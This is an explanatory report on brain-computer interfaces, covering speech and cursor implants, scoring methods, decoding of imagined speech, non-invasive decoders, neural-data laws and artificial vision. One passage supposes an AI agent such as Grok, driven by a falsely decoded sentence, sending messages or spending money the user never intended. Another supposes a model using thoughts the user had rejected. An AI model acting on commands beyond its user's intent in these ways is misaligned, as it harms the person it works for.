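|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Bennett, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 5.2 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| Surface electrodes (2023) | 78 | 6.5 | 1,024 | 25.5% |
| Harrell, prompted, vocalized | 30.6 | 2.6 | 125,000 | under 1% |
| Harrell, prompted, silent | 49.7 | 4.1 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
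| Harrell, everyday use | 56.1 | 4.7 | 125,000 | unknown |

Pat Bennett, a former human resources director with ALS, had four small sensors implanted in her brain in March 2022. Goldman (2023), in *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person’s intended words to computer screen*, reports that after four months of research sessions she reached 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for a BCI. Nearly one word in four was wrong with the large vocabulary, though the error rate was 9.1% when the vocabulary was limited to 50 words. UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*, based on a later News-Medical item, only repeats these results.

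The other 2023 system recorded from the surface of the brain and averaged 78 words a minute. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) notes that the technology can also recreate a participant's voice from before the injury and animate a face to match. The system's error rate was slightly higher than Bennett's, even though its vocabulary of 1,024 words made decoding easier.

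Better software has since decoded Bennett's recordings much more accurately. The Stanford team released them for a public competition and held back 1,200 sentences as a test. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) reports a word error rate of 9.7% for the organizers' own decoder and 5.8% for the best entry. These programs worked on stored data, so they didn't have to keep up with a conversation, but the results show that poor recordings can't have caused most of the original errors. Harrell also had more electrodes than participants in most earlier studies, who had 96 or 128, and he spoke more slowly than Bennett in the tests. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effects of software, electrode count and speaking speed.

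Hardware has advanced too. Paradromics's Connexus implant sends its data wirelessly through intact skin, so its user doesn't need connectors like Harrell's. In September 2026, the company announced that the first person to receive it, a Michigan woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease, was using it to speak freely. She had received the implant in June. The company says that her first free sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", came out without errors, and that she later talked to her grandchildren by phone. But the announcement doesn't include a speed or error rate, and a few successful sentences chosen by the manufacturer are weak evidence of typical performance.

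Matt Angle, the company's chief executive, calls the technology a "conduit between human intention and AI" and expects it to help users query and control AI models more effectively. That would be a real gain for someone who can't type or speak. But a speech decoder produces text, so an AI model would receive the same kind of message from a Connexus user as from someone typing, and at Harrell's speed the text would arrive about half as fast as an expert types.

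### What a single participant can establish

Harrell's case showed that electrodes inside the cortex can support independent speech at home for years, which nobody knew before. After 678 days, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of his arrays could still detect spikes. On the three arrays that responded strongly to speech, the pattern of activity also remained similar over more than 18 months. But results from one person don't show how often others would do as well. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) includes people with brainstem strokes, whose injuries differ from Harrell's, among the most realistic candidates for such implants.

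The study also can't establish which improvements mattered most. Card and colleagues list 29 updates to the system, from a new decoder to more replacement words to choose from, and Harrell changed his way of speaking during the same period. Some effects are fairly clear, such as the immediate rise in accuracy after the team fixed a bug on day 412. But the researchers didn't alternate between the old decoder and the new transformer in his daily use, so practice and other updates may account for part of the improvement he noticed after the switch. He also had a dedicated team adapting the software to his requests, which an ordinary patient wouldn't have.

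The evidence about safety is even weaker. Harrell had no serious complications from the operation, but if one patient in ten had serious complications, nine out of ten single-patient studies would report none.

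## Moving a cursor by thought: Neuralink's implant and the bits-per-second score

Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded, makes an implant called the N1 that lets paralysed people move a computer cursor by trying to move a hand. The N1 is about the size of a coin, sits in the skull and sends out its recordings wirelessly, so users don't need connectors through the skin like Harrell's. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, it has 1,024 electrodes, four times as many as Harrell has, spread across 64 flexible threads. A surgical robot, the R1, inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

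### Steering by trying to move

Neurons in the motor cortex change their firing rate when someone tries to move, even if the muscles no longer respond. To calibrate a typical cursor decoder, the user tries to move towards targets on a screen while the software records the activity at each electrode. The software has each target's position, so it can calculate how the activity varies with the user's intended direction.

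A simple decoder then computes the cursor's velocity as a weighted sum of the activity on all the electrodes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that electrode A has a weight of +5 for rightward movement and electrode B a weight of −5. If A picks up 20 spikes a second more than usual and B picks up 4 fewer, the cursor moves right at 5 × 20 + (−5) × (−4) = 120 pixels a second. A second sum gives the vertical velocity. The decoder registers a click when it detects the activity that accompanies a different attempted movement, such as pressing down a finger.

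The user watches the cursor and corrects its course, so it will still reach the target even if the decoder makes small errors along the way. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own publications, participants begin by trying to move their hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor.

A decoder becomes less accurate as the recorded activity drifts, so Neuralink's participants spent an average of 55 minutes a week on calibration, according to CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company has since used more than 50,000 hours of recordings to train networks that convert drifting signals into a more stable form. For some participants, this cut calibration from about 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials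 reach 50,000 hours* adds that a model moved from one participant to another, with 99% of its weights unchanged, outperformed the second person's existing decoder. If that works for other pairs of people, new users might need much less calibration.

### Permission for a trial

Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024 and had 21 by January 2026, in trials across the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. By November 2026 it had more than 30, and that month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin LINK, a trial in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence of safety and effectiveness that regulators consider when a company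 asks to sell a device. Neuralink's earlier PRIME trial was an early feasibility study, which tests whether a design is safe and functional enough to develop further.

The FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, so Neuralink still can't sell the N1, according to Cotidianul's *Elon Musk a primit undă verde pentru implantul de cip în creier*. The article adds that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. Federal law similarly limits Harrell's implant to investigational use, according to *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, which studied his cursor control.

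### Scoring the grid task

Neuralink measures cursor control with Webgrid, a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click on it before the next one appears. Academic teams use similar tasks. For example, *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* used a grid task to compare a wireless implant system with a cabled one. The score in bits per second is

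log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. On a 30 × 30 grid, N is 900 and each net correct selection is worth log₂ 899, or about 9.81 bits. Someone who makes 55 correct selections and 5 incorrect ones in a minute has 50 net correct selections and scores 9.81 × 50/60, or about 8.2 bits per second.

The formula is easier to understand if you think of the squares as keys on a keyboard. One key has to be "delete", which leaves N − 1 keys for the message, and every mistake takes an extra correct selection to erase. A player who gets half the selections wrong therefore scores zero. That player's clicks still convey information, because each one narrows down the possibilities. If the errors fell evenly on the other 899 squares, each click would convey about 3.9 bits. The score is lower because it measures how quickly someone could produce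 a corrected message.

The score also depends on the number of squares. Sixty net selections a minute score 5.1 bits per second on a grid of 36 squares, but 9.8 on a grid of 900. Smaller squares take longer to hit, which partly offsets this advantage, but a laboratory can still raise its scores by finding the grid size that suits its users best. Scores from different grids are therefore only roughly comparable.

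Everyday computer use rarely involves choosing among 900 equally likely squares. Clicking one of 20 equally likely links on a web page conveys only 4.3 bits, however precisely the cursor lands. Text entry is also much slower than the grid scores suggest. Neuralink reports that participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by associating letters with ten imagined fingers, which is about 3.3 bits per second by the typist's conversion.

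### The implant against the mouse

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury, scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) calls this a world record for a human using a BCI cursor. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* cites earlier scores of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 from three participants in a 2017 Stanford study. Arbaugh later reached 8.0, and in October 2026 Neuralink announced a score of 11.32 by a participant it calls P15.

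| Person and device | Bits per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Three BCI users (2017) | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 | Stanford researchers |
| Arbaugh, first session (2024) | 4.6 | Neuralink |
| Arbaugh, by May 2024 | 8.0 | Neuralink |
| P15, implant record (2026) | 11.32 | Neuralink |
| Able-bodied people with a mouse, average | 8 to 10 | Neuralink |
| Best score at the company | 17.1 | Neuralink |

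The last figure comes from *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on the enthusiasts' site ElonX. It must have been achieved by hand, because it is far above the implant record. On that player's 35 × 35 grid, it corresponds to 100 net correct selections a minute. P15's score would require about 69 a minute on a 900-square grid.

Neuralink's claim that P15 outperformed most able-bodied people may be true, but it compares one person's best score with other people's average. Practice also helps, and ElonX says that Arbaugh plays Webgrid every day, whereas most mouse users have never tried it. The best implant score is about two-thirds of the best score by hand. Neuralink produced all of the recent figures, and CHIP.pl cautions that they come from the company's own technical publication. A fairly inexpensive independent test, with implant users and practised mouse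 users playing on the same grid, would settle how the two compare.

Despite these reservations, the implant has brought some paralysed people close to ordinary mouse speed, which matters more to them than a record. Before the surgery, Arbaugh mainly used a stylus held in his mouth. A carer had to put it in place, he could use it only while upright, and it kept him from speaking normally. With the implant he can work lying in bed, and he once used it for 69 hours in a week.

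The scores also fit Zheng and Meister's estimate that behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. In 2024, Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude" in the coming years. In roughly the two years after Arbaugh scored 8.0, the record rose by a factor of 1.4.

### What more electrodes buy

Arbaugh's implant accidentally tested how many electrodes are needed to control a cursor. In the weeks after his operation, many of the threads slipped out of place. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working. His daily best score fell to about 2 bits per second. Neuralink then made its recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons, improved the decoder and redesigned the user interface, and his score climbed back to around 8. ElonX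 reports a later best of 9.51, with still only about 15% of the electrodes working.

With about 150 working electrodes, Arbaugh came close to the average score with a mouse. This makes sense because a cursor needs only two velocities and a click. Extra electrodes mainly help the decoder average out noise. If they all carried the same signal with independent noise, the error would shrink with the square root of their number, so going from 154 electrodes to 1,024 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.6. Neighbouring neurons share some of their noise, so the real benefit is smaller.

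Extra electrodes should help more when the user has to control many things at once, such as the joints of a robotic arm, or when the decoder has to distinguish dozens of speech sounds. They also serve as spares. An implant that started with 150 electrodes and lost 85% of them would have only about 22 left.

Companies often advertise capacity with numbers that measure something else. Paradromics says its benchmark, SONIC, gives rates 10 to 20 times higher than those in clinical trials by Neuralink or BrainGate, the academic programme that includes Harrell. But Paradromics ran SONIC on sheep, not people. It played tones to two sheep with implants in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and measured how much information about the tones its software could recover. The two animals' averages were 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second, nine to ten months after implantation.

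The sheep's brains responded to tones that the experimenters chose, and the sheep weren't trying to communicate anything. SONIC therefore measures how much the implant can read from a brain area when plenty of information is coming in through the ears. That is a useful test of hardware, particularly because it also measures delay, and a cursor is easier to steer when the delay is short. The rate stayed above 100 bits per second with a total delay of 11 milliseconds.

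A chip's wireless data rate is a third quantity. BISC, a brain-implant chip that Columbia University engineers described in *Nature Electronics* in December 2025, has a fast wireless link for sending raw recordings out of the body. A link's data rate includes every sample, even noise and activity unrelated to what the user wants, so it can exceed the message rate by as much as Harrell's raw recordings do.

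### When the software guesses the target

Software can make up for a weak brain signal by working out what the user probably wants. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles tested such an "AI copilot" in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the four participants wore EEG caps and had no implants. Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. A decoder turned their brain signals into movements, while an AI system with a camera tracked the movements and surroundings, inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

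In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot on both tasks. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and couldn't complete the task without it. Four participants are too few to show how much a typical paralysed person would gain, but finishing a task he otherwise couldn't is a substantial improvement.

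We can learn much less from it about the bandwidth from the brain. If the man had been free to choose the order of the four blocks and which of four positions each one went to, he would have had 24 × 24 = 576 options, or about 9.2 bits. Over six and a half minutes, that is roughly 0.02 bits per second. The copilot could supply most of the detail of each movement because it could see the blocks. After three were in place, it would hardly have needed a brain signal to identify the fourth.

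As with predictive text, the person supplies only the information the software couldn't have guessed. On a 900-square grid with random targets, that is about 9.8 bits per selection. If the context makes one target 50% likely, the person supplies only 1 bit by choosing it, but the grid formula still gives 9.8. The score then measures the combined performance of the person and the software.

Prediction doesn't always inflate the score. Neuralink is testing a "teleporting" cursor that jumps straight to the target the decoder predicts the user intends. If the targets are random and the decoder can't access them, any correct guess must draw on the user's brain activity. Researchers could measure a copilot's own contribution by replacing the brain signal with random noise and seeing what the software still achieves. They could also ask users to pursue goals to which the copilot assigns a low probability,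 since a system that guesses well on average may make an unusual choice harder to carry out, much as a speech decoder replaces an unexpected word.

Neuralink has gone further with a prototype that hands whole tasks to Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a test in the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and Grok takes control of the computer to carry it out. A request of 30 characters, or about 30 bits, could set off hundreds of clicks. This could save him a great deal of effort, but Grok chooses everything the request doesn't specify.

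In the same test, engineers added software that detects when he is trying to speak, so he doesn't have to press a button to start and stop recording. Harrell's speech decoder sometimes produced sentences while he was asleep. An agent that acted on a false sentence could send a message or spend money, so it would be safer for the agent to show its plan and wait for a separate confirmation before doing anything that is hard to undo.

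### Loose threads and brain surgery

The FDA rejected Neuralink's application for a human trial in 2022. Its concerns were the risk of wires migrating to other parts of the brain, the lithium battery, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue, according to the Christian Post's *Elon Musk's brain chip startup gets FDA approval to start human trials*, which cites Reuters. The agency allowed a trial the following year.

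The wires did move, but the known problem was that threads pulled out of the brain. About a month after surgery, Arbaugh noticed that the implant had nearly stopped working, and he first thought it was a software bug. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* reports that Neuralink traced the fault to the threads but didn't disclose it until months later, in May 2024. When Arbaugh asked whether the implant could be removed, fixed or replaced, the medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation and gather more information. Better software eventually restored his cursor control, but the threads stayed where they were.

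For the second participant, surgeons reduced how much the brain moved during the operation and narrowed the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, published the following month, reports no thread retraction. But only about 400 of his 1,024 electrodes were picking up signals, so electrodes can fail to provide useful data for other reasons. Neuralink says the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh.

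The company also says that it had recorded no serious adverse events related to the device by January 2026. That is stronger evidence than Harrell's single case, but if the risk of a serious complication were one in ten, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none among 21 people. The claim also covers only events that the company classifies as serious and related to the device, so a patient can lose most of his electrodes, and for a time most of his control over a computer, without being counted.

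The UCLA team, which has its own wearable system to promote, considers the benefits of today's implants too small to justify the risks and costs of neurosurgery. Arbaugh would probably disagree. Whether surgery is worthwhile also depends on what else a patient can use. Someone who can comfortably use an eye tracker has less to gain from an implant than someone who is losing control of their eyes.

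An implant's lifespan is just as important, because a paralysed person in their twenties may need one for decades. Hahn et al. (2025) studied 14 BrainGate participants who received rigid electrode arrays between 2004 and 2019, tracking how many electrodes still recorded spikes and how well the signals could guide a cursor. Neuralink's flexible threads have been in people only since January 2024. The N1 also contains a rechargeable battery, which will eventually wear out. Replacing the implant would require another operation to insert new threads into tissue that the first set had already disturbed.

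## Decoding imagined speech, and the privacy of thought

Speech implants like Casey Harrell's decode attempts to speak, which are tiring for people with little control of their mouth or breathing. Imagining the words would take less effort and might be faster, but an implant that decodes imagined speech might pick up thoughts its user never meant to share. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) examined both the benefit and the risk in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. The Stanford-led team worked with four people who already had electrodes in the motor cortex. They were Harrell, Pat Bennett and two others, a woman who had had a brainstem stroke and a man with ALS who can move only his eyes.

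### Imagined words and sentences

The researchers started with seven one-syllable words, which participants tried to say, mouthed, imagined, heard or read silently. To imagine the words, some participants imagined moving their mouths and others imagined a voice, their own or someone else's. Harrell later did both, imagining that he moved his mouth and a well-known actor's voice came out.

A simple classifier choosing among seven words correctly identified 97.9% of the words that Bennett tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Seven equally likely words carry log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits each. If the errors were spread evenly over the other six words, her attempted words conveyed about 2.6 bits each and her imagined words about 1.3, or half as much.

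Imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted ones, only weaker. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people's brains and found a related effect, with more activity in speech motor areas when participants imagined syllables loudly. Hearing and silent reading also produced weaker versions of the pattern in Kunz and colleagues' participants. For the woman with the stroke, the classifier did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80%).

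Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time, using the same kind of pipeline as Harrell's speech system. The decoder was trained on up to an hour of imagined sentences plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14% of words wrong for Harrell, 24% for Bennett and 33% for the woman with the stroke. Harrell and the woman with the stroke also tried the full vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. Those sessions had only 15 to 29 test sentences each, so the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Harrell's error rate when he silently attempts to speak is 3.5%, so for now imagining speech would be more comfortable for him but much less accurate.

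### What leaked

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined sentences better than chance. An ordinary speech implant might therefore pick up private thoughts, so Kunz and colleagues looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce.

In one task, Bennett memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. Activity in her speech cortex before she moved showed which arrows she had seen, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. Her hand movement probably doesn't explain the effect, which vanished when she had to remember a single arrow or copy a line drawing. The effect grew stronger when the researchers asked her to memorize the arrows in words. The woman with the stroke showed a weaker version of it.

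In another task, she and Harrell counted the shapes of one kind and colour in a grid of 100. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. It scored each number independently of the one before, so it couldn't favour counting upwards. But with the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, decoding produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for the woman, although each grid had at least ten shapes to count.

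Finally, Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about things like a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences. They didn't publish the output, partly for the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what people had been thinking. Decoders today pick up only fragments of free thought, mainly from thinking that already takes the form of words, such as counting or rehearsing a list. People differ in how much they think in words.

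### Two ways to keep a decoder quiet

Brain activity differs between trying to speak and imagining speaking. Kunz and colleagues averaged the activity over all attempted words and over all imagined words, then subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting direction in the space of recorded activity the motor-intent dimension. They removed it with the same subtraction that researchers use to ablate a direction in a language model. This barely affected how well a classifier identified words, but made it much worse at telling attempted speech from imagined speech. The difference was present even in the man who can move only his eyes.

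A decoder can learn to use this difference. Developers normally train speech decoders on attempted speech alone. Kunz and colleagues added recordings of imagined sentences, all labelled as silence. In tests on stored recordings, the retrained decoder stayed about as accurate on attempted speech and effectively stopped producing output for imagined speech. Nobody has confirmed this in live use. The researchers also prompted the imagined sentences in the test, so the result doesn't show that the decoder would ignore a spontaneous memory or counting under one's breath.

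Someone who wants to communicate by imagining speech needs a different safeguard. The researchers gave Bennett an unlocking phrase, "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because its sounds are distinctive and it rarely comes up. The software suppressed all text unless it detected the phrase. Bennett imagined 40 sentences, once with the phrase in front and once without it, and the lock worked correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

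That is a good result for a first test, but only 40 trials checked whether the system stayed locked. Even if it had stayed locked in all of them, the true rate of false openings could still be about 7%, which would be far too high for someone who thinks hundreds of sentences between messages. The phrase also had an even chance of starting each sentence in the test. In daily life it would be much rarer, so engineers could make the lock stricter, but it would then sometimes fail to open for a user who wants to speak.

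A more basic limit is that the lock doesn't stop the implant from recording. The decoder has to process everything to notice the phrase, much as a smart speaker has to listen for its name. The phrase controls what appears on the screen, and whoever controls the software could switch the lock off.

### Reading language from outside the skull

Few people have electrodes in their brains, so for most of us the risk to mental privacy depends on what devices can read without surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows in some detail where brain activity occurs, but it tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind that activity by seconds. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) explains that each image therefore mixes the effects of all the words heard over several seconds. At 160 words a minute, a five-second window contains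 about 13 words.

In 2023, Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin got round this by having a language model propose word sequences and keeping those whose predicted brain responses best matched the scans. Their decoder recovered the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. The study had only three participants, each of whom had to listen to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, as Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre. Decoding also needed the person's cooperation, which protected their privacy. A decoder trained on other people's scans hardly worked, and participants could defeat one trained on their own scans by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

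EEG and its magnetic counterpart, MEG, are fast enough to follow individual words, but their sensors sit centimetres from the neurons, so each one picks up a blend of activity from a wide area. The skull also smears the electrical signals that EEG records. The magnetic fields that MEG records pass through the skull with less distortion, but they are extremely weak and easily lost in noise from the surroundings and the rest of the body.

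The accuracy of Meta's Brain2Qwerty decoder depended heavily on the sensor. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 healthy volunteers while they typed sentences they had just memorized. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. For the best MEG participant, it got 19% wrong. It mostly confused letters that are close together on the keyboard, which suggests that it was decoding finger movements rather than language. Its language model could also correct the volunteers' typing errors. When one person typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", the decoder produced the intended Spanish sentence, "El beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

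A second version followed in June 2026. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, trained it on 22,000 sentences from nine typists, each recorded for ten hours. It no longer needs the exact time of each keystroke, and it gets 39% of words wrong on average. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports an error rate of 22% for the best participant, compared with under 2% for typing with an implant. Adding a language model cut the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%, because the language model writes a fluent sentence even when the signal is too weak to support one. For example, the system decoded one volunteer's "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs".

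Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls the system capable of real-time decoding and contrasts its 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. Both claims need qualification. The Decoder reports that the system is not yet used in real time, and The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) adds that the scanner fills a room and that completely paralysed people can't type. The 8% probably comes from fMRI, since The Decoder cites word error rates of 92 to 94% for an earlier fMRI study. A decoder that aims for the gist of a story will score badly on exact words.

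### Accuracy without a brain

Decoders of heard speech have a more serious problem, because they can guess words from how long they last. The method in *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* takes three seconds of recording from the start of each word and decodes all the words of a sentence together. Neighbouring recordings overlap, so a neural network can align them and work out how long each word lasted. Duration alone is a strong clue, because "the", for example, is shorter than most words.

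In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that contained no information about the speech. The decoder identified 22.0% of common words correctly with the artificial signals and 22.3% with real MEG recordings. When it had to decode each word separately, which removes the timing clue, accuracy fell to 5.8% with artificial signals and 9.5% with real recordings. Jayalath and Parker Jones confirmed the effect in 32 more people.

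Decoding words separately became the better method once the researchers combined it with a language model and repeated recordings. With one recording of each word, 65.6% of words were wrong. Averaging five recordings cut this to 36.6%, because the brain's response to a word is similar each time while much of the noise varies. The sentences used a 92-word vocabulary, and the decoder was given the time each word began. In *MEG2text*, a technical report from the company Uploading, Yang and Duan (2026) report that the right word was among their decoder's top ten guesses 64% of the time, which is progress but still far from producing readable sentences.

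| What people did | Recording | Vocabulary | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined sentences | Implant | 50 | 14–33% | Kunz and colleagues |
| Imagined sentences | Implant | 125,000 | 26–54% | Kunz and colleagues |
| Typed sentences | MEG | Open | 39% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Heard words once | MEG | 92 | 65.6% | Jayalath and Parker Jones |
| Heard words five times | MEG | 92 | 36.6% | Jayalath and Parker Jones |

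None of the MEG results involves private thought. The typists moved their fingers, and the listeners heard real speech, which produces a stronger response than imagined speech. Nobody is close to reading an unwilling person's thoughts with a scanner, but future decoders may need less cooperation. According to *Text Without Typing*, the second Brain2Qwerty had a median word error rate of 66.5% when trained on one person at a time and 47.8% when trained on all nine together. If other people's data can replace some of a user's own, a future decoder might need far less than ten hours from each new user.

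### Sending without choosing to

A person typing to a chatbot can delete a sentence before sending it. Attempted speech preserves some of that control, because the speaker has to decide to move. With imagined speech, the decision to communicate is much less distinct, because people use the same inner voice to try out a remark, reject it and settle on another. A decoder connected directly to an AI model could pass on the rejected remark too. The model might then adjust its answer to something the user had decided not to say, or the company behind it might use the remark for advertising, and the user might never find out.

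Stored recordings add to the risk because decoders improve. Later software decoded Bennett's old recordings better than the original software did. Cathy Kipp, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's neural-data law, asked in The Colorado Sun (2025) what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect today. Deleting raw recordings once the decoder has used them would protect people better than a promise not to decode them, although developers need some recordings to keep decoders accurate.

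### What the law covers

Chile was the first country to act, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. The amendment leaves the detailed conditions to ordinary legislation. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a consumer EEG headset.

More than 190 countries adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal and gives guidance on consent, mental privacy and protecting children. Its safeguards cover neural data and other information that could reveal mental states, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026). But the Recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy notes, so users can't sue under it if their thoughts are exposed.

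The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. Five states have passed one, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of that report. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) explains that most of these states extended existing consumer privacy laws by classing neural data as "sensitive". Montana extended its genetic privacy law instead. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* advises companies in the first four states that they must disclose in their privacy policies what neural data they collect and how they use it.

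The definitions differ in what they cover. According to Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*, California's covers signals from the whole nervous system, but not inferences from other kinds of data. Connecticut's is limited to the central nervous system, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would probably be covered in California but not in Connecticut. Colorado requires consent only when a company uses the data to identify people, so a company that already knows who its customer is could argue that decoding her words doesn't identify her.

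These laws mainly target consumer products such as headsets and earbuds. Federal health privacy law covers brain data collected in medical care, but most consumer devices fall outside it. Enforcement is also a weakness. Most of the bills introduced in 2026 rely on state attorneys general, although some in Illinois and Vermont included a right for individuals to sue (Cooley, 2026).

The largest gap in these state laws concerns how neural data is used after it is collected. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate an AI system that might use it. In 2025 California's legislature considered a stricter rule for companies that supply BCIs (Arnold & Porter, 2025). It would have let them use neural data only for the purpose they collected it for, and required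 them to delete it afterwards. Under that rule, a company that recorded brain activity to run a speech decoder couldn't reuse the recordings to target advertisements or train an unrelated AI model.

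## Writing images into the brain: artificial vision

Speech and cursor implants carry information out of the brain. Sending information in is harder, and artificial vision is a demanding test of how much an implant can write, because an image requires many signals at once, each in the right place. The simplest artificial image is a phosphene, a spot of light that a person sees when an electrode stimulates the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. A person can see phosphenes even if their eyes don't work or are missing. Neighbouring points on the primary visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the electrode's position determines where the phosphene appears.

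This suggests implanting hundreds of electrodes, connecting them to a camera and treating each phosphene as a pixel. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, compare this idea to the lights on a football scoreboard and consider it misleading.

### Why electrodes are not pixels

Current spreads through brain tissue, so an electrode also activates neurons it doesn't touch. In Fine and Boynton's formula for electrodes on the surface of the cortex, the current 0.1 millimetres beyond the electrode's edge is 1/(1 + 675 × 0.1²), or about 13%, of the current at the electrode. Raising the current activates neurons further out, which makes the phosphene larger as well as brighter.

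Surface electrodes also need currents of several milliamperes. *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies* explains that these electrodes have to be millimetres wide to reduce the risk of the current splitting water into gas. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex need only tens of microamperes and can be much smaller, so more of them fit.

But smaller electrodes make phosphenes smaller only up to a point. Each neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to one patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Fine and Boynton built a "virtual patient", a simulation that predicts a phosphene by adding up the receptive fields of all the neurons an electrode activates. In their model, a receptive field measures 0.16 + 0.08 × E degrees, where E is its distance in degrees from the centre of gaze. At five degrees, it measures 0.56 degrees, about the width of the full moon.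 Shrinking an electrode below a radius of about a quarter of a millimetre brings little benefit, because the receptive fields already set the size of the phosphene. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.8 with the brightness and size of phosphenes that patients had reported in earlier experiments.

People with healthy eyes see much finer detail than a single receptive field because the brain compares the responses of many neurons. These neurons differ in which edge orientations they respond to, and in whether they respond to light or dark. Even one star in the night sky produces a specific pattern across hundreds or thousands of them. An electrode activates whichever neurons are nearby, and a very small electrode may reach mostly neurons that respond to edges of similar orientation, so the person sees a streak or an irregular blob instead of a dot. Producing a detailed picture would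 require activating individual neurons in the right pattern, and nobody knows how to do that.

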